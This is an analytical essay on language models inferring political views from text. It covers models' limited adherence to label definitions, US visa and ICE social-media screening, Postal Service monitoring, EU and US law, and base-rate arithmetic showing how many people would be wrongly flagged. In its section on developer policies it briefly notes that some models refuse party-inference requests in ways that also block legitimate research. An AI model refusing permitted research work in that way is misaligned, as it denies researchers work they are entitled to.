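Instructions usually define the label a model is asked to assign. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested whether nine models apply the definitions they are given. They used five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive writing. They first gave each model only the name of the label, then added the collection's definition, worked examples or both. They also tried prompts optimised by software.

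The extra information corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. With two possible labels, random guessing on those texts would have corrected half of them, although guessing on every text would also have made half of the right answers wrong. Errors that a model had made with more than 90% reported confidence were the hardest to fix, and only 20.8% of them were corrected. Adding instructions over three rounds, the last of which asked the model to reconsider, corrected 18.7%.

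Before any labelling, the researchers also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to the official definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections). A model whose own definition already matches the official one therefore has an advantage that a prompt does not fully provide.

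Definitions did affect the models, however, though they changed how readily a model used a label more than they corrected its mistakes. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different collection, a narrow definition of hate speech made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 points, and a broad definition of toxicity in gaming made them flag too many, by 13 points. The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong.

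The study covered toxicity, irony and subjectivity, not politics, but "conservative", "moderate" and "extreme" have at least as many definitions as "toxic". A model told to use a European definition of "liberal" may still label some texts by the American one. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence scores helped identify the posts on which it was right about party. But those scores would not reveal that a model was using the wrong definition, because it can be equally confident under either. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary for general readers, Casanova and colleagues advise asking a model for its own definition before using the model, and trying several wordings of the official definition to see how much the labels change.

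## Screening by governments and employers

Governments and employers also judge people's politics from their writing, and people can lose a visa or a job as a result. The table lists four American cases. Auditors or courts have examined the visa and Postal Service cases closely, and in both, people rather than software drew the conclusions. None of the agencies seems to have published how often its judgments were right.

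| Case | What the searchers looked for | Who reviewed the results | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department, student visas, from 2025 | Support for Hamas, and later other views | Analysts and senior officials | Loss of a visa, arrest, deportation |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), request for contractors, reported in 2025 | Threats to staff, and positive, neutral or negative posts about the agency | The contractor, then ICE supervisors | Closer investigation |
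| Postal Service, 2021 | Words such as "protest" and "attack" | Analysts | Reports to other agencies |
| Environmental Protection Agency, staff messages, reported in 2025 | Hostility to Donald Trump or Elon Musk | Unknown | Unknown |

### Student visas

In March 2025, the news site Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported that the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, publicly named the programme "Catch and Revoke" the following month. He had earlier refused to explain how officials were identifying people, because they were still looking for more.

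The labour unions UAW, CWA and AFT, whose members include many university workers, sued over the programme in October 2025. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes. It also alleges that the software could process the posts of all 55 million visa holders. The claims about AI rely largely on press reports and contract documents, and no court has yet ruled on whether they are true.

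Courts have established more about the human part of the work. The facts come from a nine-day trial in Massachusetts in 2025, and both sides accepted them in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a later case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Homeland Security analysts received about 5,000 names. At least three quarters of their leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names and sent those reports to more senior officials.

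Several people looked at each case, but the later reviews changed little. The Massachusetts judge found that officials approved action against almost everyone whose name the analysts passed on, and called the process "essentially frictionless". Reviewers who rarely disagree with the first judgment can correct few of its errors.

The reviewers also had no agreed definition of what they were looking for. Nobody told the official in charge of the analysts what "supporting terrorist organisations" meant. The consular official who wrote recommendations for Rubio never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, although the State Department has a web page defining it. Without an agreed definition, there are no correct answers to check decisions against, so nobody could calculate an error rate even with access to every file. A language model without a definition would apply its own, and Casanova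 and colleagues found that models often keep doing so even after being given the official one.

In one report, analysts concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, immigration agents arrested him, and a Homeland Security spokeswoman accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda. Support for Palestinians and support for Hamas are stances towards different targets, so accurately labelling someone's posts as pro-Palestinian is not evidence that they support Hamas.

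The government says it aims to protect Americans. An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 made it policy to protect citizens from foreigners who "espouse hateful ideology", and another order concerned antisemitic harassment and violence. Officials have described a visa as a privilege granted to guests, which the government can withdraw.

It is unclear how many people have lost visas over their opinions. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* refers to reports of thousands of student visas revoked or terminated under Catch and Revoke. But according to the American Institute of Physics, the State Department has said that most of the 8,000 student visas it revoked in 2025 followed encounters with the police over criminal activity. The department has publicly confirmed some cases involving opinions. In October 2025, it revoked six people's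 visas over comments on the murder of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk and posted examples of what they had written.

The State Department extended mandatory social media reviews to all applicants for student and exchange visas in June 2025, and to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas that December. The unions, citing The New York Times, allege that immigration officers received new instructions on permanent residence applications in March 2026. The instructions reportedly give "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" as an example of a post that should count heavily against an applicant.

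### Court rulings on the visa programme

In September 2025, the Massachusetts court ruled that the government had deliberately targeted noncitizens for their political speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in October 2026, when the government filed the document that the Knight First Amendment Institute lists as *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

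The California ruling followed on 28 August 2026 and concerned the two immigration laws themselves. One lets the Secretary of State make a person deportable for activities that harm American foreign policy, and the other lets him revoke a visa at his discretion. The government conceded that both restrict speech by viewpoint when officials apply them to protected speech. The judge held that this use of either law is unconstitutional, and that both are too vague for people to know what they may safely write.

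The judge ruled on what the law means but did not order the government to stop. Only the Supreme Court can block the deportation provision. An order on visas might have required the student newspaper and an anonymous student who brought the case to reveal identities they were trying to protect. The government has appealed this ruling too, and Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal* reports that the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly.

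The government asked the court to dismiss the unions' lawsuit, arguing that the unions lacked standing because they had not suffered the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the request on 1 October. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the government uses AI as the unions claim. If the two sides go on to exchange evidence, that evidence could show what the software assesses and whether anyone has tested it.

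Another ruling concerned opinions that officials inferred from people's jobs. In May 2025, Rubio announced a policy under which consular officers searched visa applicants' résumés and public profiles for work such as content moderation, fact-checking and research on misinformation, which the administration regards as censorship. According to *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (2026), a federal judge suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 as unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination. A job title is a weak proxy label for political stance, since people moderate content for many reasons, including needing the work.

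### Negative comments about ICE

ICE's request for contractors became widely known in February 2025 through Biddle's *ICE Is Hiring Contractors to Track Negative Comments Online*, an article in The Intercept. The Independent reports that ICE posted the request in November 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and wanted replies by 6 January 2025. The request is nevertheless often described as a 2025 one by the Trump administration. The agency already had a $5.5 million contract, due to expire in March, for a service with the same name.

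ICE attributed the request to an increase in threats to its agents and leaders, but it also asked the contractor to classify social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. According to The Intercept, the contractor would also report the total number of negative references to ICE from week to week. For people who made threats, it would examine earlier posts for signs of further threats. Townhall lists location tracking and psychological profiling among the methods. According to Truthout's *ICE Is Expanding Surveillance of Its Critics on Social Media*, the contractor would write daily and monthly reports and alert supervisors immediately to imminent threats.

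Sentiment is a poor measure of opposition to an agency. Someone who writes, "ICE let a violent man go again. Disgraceful," is criticizing ICE but probably wants stricter enforcement. A weekly total that counts the post as criticism might still show whether anger is rising or falling, but the label would be misleading if applied to the writer. The total could also include too many posts in African American English, because the models Törnberg tested tended to find more anger in that dialect.

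It is unclear whether the request led to a new contract, but ICE has continued to look for such services. In October 2025, it issued a request for information on contractors that could search social media and other sources for details about people it wanted to find, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations*. Agencies use such requests to gauge companies' interest before inviting bids. The same month, press reports put an ICE purchase of monitoring software from Zignal Labs at $5.7 million. The software reportedly processes more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages, though the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United States* (2025) labels the report as allegations. ICE has also sought a company to mine social media, property records and other data for signs of fraud and crime before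 they happen, according to FedScoop's *ICE seeks proprietary data and tech*.

### The Postal Service in 2021

The Postal Service has its own police force, the Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail. In March 2021, its Internet Covert Operations Program followed posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G phone networks. The posts came from right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). The leading Democrat and Republican on a House committee asked for an audit.

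Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI regulation, describes the tools as AI-enabled. The USPS Office of Inspector General's audit, *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022), describes a simpler monitoring system that continuously searched websites and messaging platforms for lists of keywords, including "protest", "attack" and "destroy". The software did not judge anyone's opinions, and a team of eight analysts interpreted the results.

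The auditors found that some searches between February and April 2021 exceeded the force's legal authority because their keywords were unrelated to the mail, postal crimes or the safety of postal staff and buildings. The programme's manager had deliberately left out postal terms to search broadly for threats and check afterwards whether they concerned the Postal Service. Of 70 reports on threats that were not part of a specific investigation, 18 identified no connection to the Postal Service, and 17 of those were about protests. Some reports could go to other agencies. A lawyer for the force later recommended removing "protest" from another list to protect people's constitutional rights.

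Nobody could check the accuracy of the analysts' work because they kept their reports but not the material behind them. Managers said the law forbids them to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except for authorised law enforcement. The inspector general answered that if the searches were authorised, as the managers insisted, the exception applied and the analysts should have kept the records. Keeping posts can create a file on someone's politics, but deleting them removes evidence that could show a report was wrong.

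The Postal Inspection Service told The Washington Times (2022) that its activities had been legal, though it agreed to a full review of the programme. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation that called for the review.

### Federal employees and private employers

The evidence is weakest for the reported searches of federal employees' messages. In April 2025, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said Musk's team at the Department of Government Efficiency was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in messages at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. No court ruling or official document seems to have confirmed the searches since.

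Private employers can also punish people for their posts. After Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025, Reuters counted more than 600 Americans whose employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined them over comments about it. Activists or politicians had drawn attention to many of the posts, so employers didn't need software to find those. Screening companies sell employers automated checks of job applicants' social media, but it isn't known how often employers use these to judge political opinions.

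### What people stop writing

Monitoring can affect people whom nobody flags. In the California case, the government agreed that many noncitizen writers at Stanford University's student newspaper had declined to cover pro-Palestinian protests. One editor quit because of their visa status, and other writers asked the paper to take down old articles. The anonymous student who joined the lawsuit had closed her main social media account and stopped attending protests. She now showed her support in public only by wearing watermelon earrings, a common pro-Palestinian symbol, which she could quickly remove.

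The unions allege similar effects among their members, saying that some have left leadership roles or avoided union events. They also say that American citizens are keeping quiet online to protect noncitizen relatives and colleagues. These accounts come from people and organisations that sued the government, so they do not show how common such self-censorship is.

Self-censorship also makes later judgments less reliable. If people delete their political posts or write only what seems safe, the remaining text contains less evidence of their views, and the stance they express differs more from their private attitudes. A model tested on posts written before monitoring began could therefore be less accurate on posts written during it.

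### European law on inferred opinions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This protection covers opinions that can be inferred as well as those stated directly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish declarations naming their partners. It held that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation are as protected as a direct statement of it. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so even a wrong guess about someone's party can break the law.

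The Austrian postal company used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour. A man who had not consented was offended to learn which party the company had linked him to, and sued for compensation. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that he did not have to show that his harm was serious, but that a breach of the GDPR without any harm did not entitle him to compensation.

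One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. It may apply to a public post endorsing a party, but it is harder to apply to a party preference that a model inferred from posts about cars. The court has also read the exception narrowly. In 2024, it ruled that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

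The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions about people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an organisation could not avoid the rule by having an employee approve nearly every label a model produced. Separate rules for police work allow the use of data on political opinions only where strictly necessary.

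The EU's AI Act offers less protection against judgments based on writing. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use people's biometric data to infer their political opinions. Biometric data come from the body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, so the ban could cover a system that guesses someone's party from a photograph but not one that guesses it from their comments. The Act's ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools has the same limit. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give sentiment analysis of written text as an example that falls outside that ban.

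The Act also bans scoring people on their behaviour or inferred characteristics when this leads to unjustified treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting, and it bans using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Both bans could cover text. Many systems for screening job applicants, assessing visa applications or profiling suspects are legal but classed as high-risk, and their providers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for the organisations that use them. A European employer would therefore have an accuracy figure, which seems to be missing from all the American cases, though the public might never see it.

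### American limits

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's protection for political opinions. The First Amendment is the main limit on the government. When the government penalises people for a viewpoint, courts presume the penalty is unconstitutional, and the government must show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

An official who punishes someone for a political opinion can violate the First Amendment even if the person doesn't hold that opinion. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a New Jersey police officer had collected a mayoral candidate's yard sign for his bedridden mother. His superiors saw him with it, assumed that he supported the candidate and demoted him. The Supreme Court ruled that he could sue despite their mistake, because his claim depended on their motive. The same principle could apply if a public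 employer demoted someone because a model had inferred the wrong political stance from a post.

Monitoring is harder to challenge before it has led to a penalty. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a case against the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only that its existence discouraged them from speaking. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed, for lack of standing, a challenge to the vetting of student visa applicants' social media (Knox 2025, *Judge Dismisses Student Visa Social Media Vetting Case*). The unions' success in October 2026 is therefore significant, though it came at an early stage.

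The Privacy Act of 1974, which the postal managers cited, restricts federal records of how people use their First Amendment rights. It protects citizens and permanent residents but not people on student visas. Civil service law also bars managers from punishing federal employees for their party affiliation.

The First Amendment does not restrict private employers, so their employees depend mainly on state law for protection. California prohibits employers from controlling their workers' political activities, New York protects some political activity outside work, and Washington, D.C., bans discrimination by party affiliation. In many other states, a private employer can legally dismiss someone over a political opinion, even if the person does not hold it.

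### A proposal to ban population-wide analysis

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI to analyse sentiment in whole populations' online speech. The group distinguishes this from following a particular suspect's public posts. It argues that a system that scans everyone draws police attention to people for their views rather than their actions. It notes that monitoring has reached the right, through the Postal Service in 2021, and the left, through the student visa reviews in 2025.

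The argument applies even if the software is accurate, because people may be as reluctant to criticise the government when the software identifies their views correctly as when it does not. Better accuracy would mean fewer people are wrongly flagged, but it would not remove this objection. The group notes that staff time and the limited accuracy of older software used to constrain investigators, and that newer systems have weakened both constraints.

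A ban's effect would depend on its wording. An agency might argue that a tool that labels posts as for or against a policy detects stance, not sentiment. Of the four American cases, only ICE's request clearly matches what the group wants to ban. The Postal Service searched for keywords, the Homeland Security analysts started from a list of 5,000 names, and the State Department's visa office may not count as a law enforcement agency. A broader ban might prevent more abuse, but it could also stop police from searching for threats of violence, the purpose ICE gave for its request.

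### What developers allow

Developers of language models also restrict political profiling. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits using its models to target individual voters based on profiles or to infer political opinions from biometric data. The terms for Meta's Llama models forbid inferring sensitive information about people without the legal right to do so.

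These rules are contracts, so a model can still perform a task they prohibit. GPT-4o almost always named a party when Lee and colleagues asked for one. Some later versions refuse more often, but training a model to refuse also blocks legitimate research, including tests of how often the model is wrong. Developers can agree on different terms with government customers, and Anthropic has said it does so for some agencies.

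Developers can enforce their rules only where they can see how people use their models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. The operators claimed to send reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. But the tool seemed to run on a version of Llama, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so banning the accounts would not have stopped it.

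## What the error rates mean for the people judged

No study has tested a model on the views that agencies and employers look for, but invented figures can still show how many people would be wrongly flagged at a given error rate.

### Screening for a rare view

Suppose a government wants to find supporters of a banned organisation among 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom (2%) support it. A language model classifies everyone from their posts, correctly identifying 80% of the supporters and 80% of everyone else.

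The model flags 1,600 of the 2,000 supporters, but it also flags 19,600 of the other 98,000 people. Although it is right about four people in five, only 7.5% of the 21,200 people on the government's list are supporters.

The 7.5% is the model's positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the model's errors and on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait:

PPV = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

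The false-positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the test flags. The table shows the result for three tests of the rare view and for a view that half the population holds.

| Test | Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 2% | 80% | 20% | 1,600 | 19,600 | 7.5% |
| Right 95% of the time | 2% | 95% | 5% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
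| Strict threshold | 2% | 30% | 1% | 600 | 980 | 38% |
| Right 80% of the time | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80% |

Even the 95% test is wrong about nearly three in four of the people it flags. The strict test misses 1,400 of the 2,000 supporters, and most of the people it flags are still not supporters. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of people. The same 80% test does far better on a view that half the population holds, so a test that scores well on two equal groups of partisans may still do poorly at finding a small minority.

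Investigators can raise the PPV without a better model by narrowing the pool first. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, looked for pregnancies in 5,018,079 Texas police reports on car crashes. About one report in a thousand mentions a pregnancy, so a model that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have produced about 50,000 false flags, compared with some 5,500 real cases. They therefore searched first for wording that suggested pregnancy, which cut the pool to 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of those. This works because officers describe pregnancy in a limited set of words. The method would probably work less well for political stance, since a search for the name of a banned organisation would also return its critics, reporters and people arguing about the news.

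### Why 80% is generous

The 80% matches Lee and colleagues' best score from general posts, which was on Reddit. If a model were right about only 68.5% of supporters and the same share of everyone else, in line with their Debate.org score, it would flag 1,370 supporters and 30,870 other people, for a PPV of 4.2%. Even on Reddit's political forums, GPT-4o scored only 0.829 per person.

Those tests were also easier than real screening because they used open partisans. Support for one organisation is narrower than party alignment, and few people write about it. A vendor that quotes 80% from a similar test has therefore not shown that its product would reach 80% on the public.

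### Repeating the test

A model that misreads a sarcastic post will probably misread it again, so running it several times corrects fewer mistakes than it would if the mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, the majority of five judgments, each right 80% of the time, would be right 94% of the time.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, had a small Llama model read nearly 3,000 incident logs from a British police force, five times each, for signs of problems such as drug misuse and homelessness. Based on its combined answers, 12.8% of incidents showed some evidence of drug misuse. After the researchers checked 250 passages by hand and corrected for the errors they found, the estimate fell to 5.0%, so at least three in five of the drug misuse flags were probably wrong. The model repeatedly made the same mistakes, such as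 treating drinking as drug use, or a stay in a hotel or hospital as homelessness. It was much better at ruling problems out, with "no evidence" labels that were right more than 96% of the time.

Forecasting questions show the same limit. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

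Using different companies' models helps only a little, as Hossain and colleagues also found. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

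Models may make the same errors because some questions are hard enough that even unrelated judges would fail on them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline chosen for independence. Kohli accounted for difficulty by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Whatever the cause, someone whose ambiguous post misleads every model is still misjudged.

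Reading more of a person's posts does not correct mistakes caused by their dialect, a habit of irony or a job that involves quoting extremists.

### Unequal errors

Suppose the 100,000 people belong to two groups of 50,000, and 2% of each group support the organisation. The model correctly flags 80% of the supporters in both groups. It wrongly flags 20% of the non-supporters in group A and 30% in group B, perhaps because it rates group B's dialect as angrier.

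The result is 9,800 wrongly flagged people in group A and 14,700 in group B. The ten-point difference is hypothetical, but Dubreuil and colleagues measured average gaps of 7 to 20 points between reading levels. An official who saw only the totals would find 10,600 flags in group A and 15,500 in group B, and might conclude that support was almost 50% more common in group B. If the official then watched group B more closely, this would produce more flags, which would seem to confirm the mistake.

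### When equal treatment has two meanings

In this example, equal false-positive rates would make the test equally accurate for both groups and its flags equally reliable. The test cannot achieve both when a larger share of one group holds the view.

Suppose that 2% of group A and 6% of group B support the organisation, and that the model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both. In group A it flags 800 supporters and 9,800 others, for a PPV of 7.5%. In group B it flags 2,400 supporters and 9,400 others, for a PPV of 20%. A flag is now much stronger evidence against someone in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these quantities:

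false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × recall

For both groups to have a PPV of 20% with recall unchanged, group A's false-positive rate would have to fall to 6.4%. An innocent member of group B would then be three times as likely as an innocent member of group A to end up on the list.

Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

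Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Such a score can be equally reliable for two groups, and also equally accurate across the groups for people who have the trait and for people who don't, only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to scores given by human officials.

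The best reply is that the rates don't need to be exactly equal across groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if users accept gaps of a few percentage points, many possible models come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and PPV at once. This held on five real datasets, even when base rates differed moderately. But small margins are less reassuring when the view is rare. With a five-point margin, a model could wrongly flag 1% of one group and 5% of another. If each group has 49,000 non-supporters, that is 490 people in the first group and 2,450 in the second.

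If the conflict cannot be avoided, someone has to decide whether it matters more for groups to have equal false-positive rates or equally reliable flags. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as the measure of fairness. One reason for doubt is that a group's rate partly depends on how many of its innocent members write things that resemble what supporters write. But equally reliable flags do not help an innocent person who loses a visa because of that resemblance.

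### Right about the population, wrong about individuals

The 80% test flags 21.2% of people when only 2% support the organisation. Anyone who reported the raw share would overstate support more than tenfold. However, if the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true figure. The flagged people are a mixture of correctly flagged supporters and wrongly flagged others, so:

share flagged = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

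Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.212 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.02

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for labels from language models, with error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. The corrected share is exactly right here, but the correction does not identify which 1,600 of the 21,200 flagged people are supporters.

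For a rare view, the correction is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If researchers assumed a rate of 20% but the real rate were 21%, they would estimate support at 3.6%. If the real rate were 19%, they would estimate 0.4%. By the method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues, estimating support to within one percentage point would take roughly 20,000 people whose real views the researchers already knew. A survey of about 750 randomly chosen people would give the same precision, provided they answered honestly. The correction is more useful when the view is common, the model is accurate or people won't answer a survey. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a model's recall is barely higher than its false-positive rate.

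The error rates also have to be measured on people like those being judged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that correcting a prevalence estimate for the model's mistakes goes wrong if those mistakes vary with the content and were measured on a convenience sample. Error rates measured on open partisans would therefore give a wrong estimate for the general public. Labeling mistakes can also distort other analyses, such as tests of whether age predicts a view. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

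Relins and Birks reached the same conclusion from real police records. They think that estimates for the whole population are defensible, though expensive to produce, but that the models make mistakes about individual incidents too often and too unpredictably to be used for operational decisions.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

The simplest argument for screening is that some mistakes are acceptable if the benefit is large enough, and that a sufficiently accurate model makes few enough of them. The first premise is reasonable, since courts and hospitals also make mistakes, but it is hard to decide what "sufficiently accurate" means.

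Whether flagging people does more good than harm depends on how bad it is to miss a supporter compared with wrongly flagging someone. If a miss is k times as bad, the PPV must be above 1/(k + 1). Chouldechova cites estimates for reoffending in which a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 15, the PPV must exceed 6.25%, and the 80% test passes with a PPV of 7.5%. At 2.6, it must exceed 27.8%, and even the 95% test only just passes. Those estimates are for crimes, which have victims, and it is much harder to say what harm results when a government fails to notice a student's opinion.

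A flag for political views is harder to check than a positive medical screening result, which weakens supporters' argument that a flag need not be a verdict. Doctors use cheap tests with a low PPV because a better test follows, and most patients who get a false alarm soon learn that they are healthy. No such test exists for political views, and the official who follows up a flag usually reads the same posts that misled the model. A false flag does little harm if it leads only to a conversation but great harm if it leads to an arrest, so no single accuracy figure can justify both.

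### Comparison with human screeners

Perhaps the fair comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the job. If officials will screen visa applicants anyway, and a model makes fewer mistakes than they do, using the model wrongs fewer applicants. Human judges also have prejudices, get tired and disagree with each other, and the trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues proved applies to them too.

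A model could be twice as accurate as the analysts and still wrongly flag far more people, because analysts who have to read every post can check thousands of people, whereas a model can check everyone. At a false-positive rate of 20%, screening 5,000 people would produce about 1,000 false flags, and screening the 55 million visa holders mentioned in the unions' lawsuit would produce almost 11 million.

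When models make the decisions, a person misjudged once is also more likely to be misjudged again than when human officials make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Any good judge would no doubt have rejected some of those applicants as poorly qualified, but shared mistakes probably explain part of the figure. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

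### Human review

Agencies often respond to such worries by promising that a person will check every flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that data-protection and AI laws both rely on this safeguard. It helps only if reviewers notice the model's mistakes.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community discussions. Without help, a majority of readers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other readers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. The suggestions did not make readers faster, but they made most of them more confident. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided readers and 0.79 when measured against the labels of readers who had seen its suggestions. An agency that cites how often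 its reviewers uphold a model's flags may therefore be measuring the model's influence on the reviewers.

How often human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with errors the researchers had planted. Reviewers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. People who were sceptical of AI did better, while a bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference. Judging whether a post supports an organisation or merely reports on it is closer to applying rules than to spotting a typing mistake.

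Suppose reviewers cleared 31% of the 19,600 false flags and kept all 1,600 correct ones. The PPV would rise from 7.5% to 10.6%. If they cleared 82%, it would rise to 31%. They would have to clear 92% for most people left on the list to be supporters.

Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and in 29 others its advice led them to correct a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported over-reliance on AI and four that did not. Over-reliance was much weaker among experts doing their usual work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the United States Military Academy both rejected correct AI advice more often than they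 accepted wrong advice.

Trained officers might therefore do better than the online workers in the other experiments. But officers who judge opinions seldom learn whether they were right, as pathologists eventually can with a diagnosis. When most flags are wrong, some distrust of the model would help reviewers, though it would also lead them to clear some real supporters.

Agencies could catch more wrong labels by having reviewers read a person's posts before seeing the label, and by including people the model did not flag. Rafe and Das used blind checks of this kind on their crash reports. An agency would also learn the model's error rates this way.

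### A right to contest

People flagged for a political view they do not hold will find the flag hard to challenge, even though they know their own opinions better than any reviewer. They first have to find out that they were flagged, then persuade someone that they do not hold the view, which is difficult to prove. An official who expects real supporters to deny holding it too will give a denial little weight.

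Appeals also help only the people who file them. If one in ten of the 19,600 wrongly flagged people appealed and every appeal succeeded, 17,640 would still be on the list. Foreign students and job applicants may be especially reluctant to appeal because they depend on the goodwill of the people judging them.

A better appeal would ask whether the posts support the label, not what the person believes. Wang and Song make this distinction for annotation, where a label can be true of a person even if nothing in the text supports it. The agency would have to name the posts it relied on, and the person could explain that one was a joke or a quotation. Officials may object that disclosure would teach real supporters what to delete. That is a serious concern when they are looking for a planned attack, but a weak reason for secrecy when someone has already lost a visa over a public post.

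### Penalising opinions

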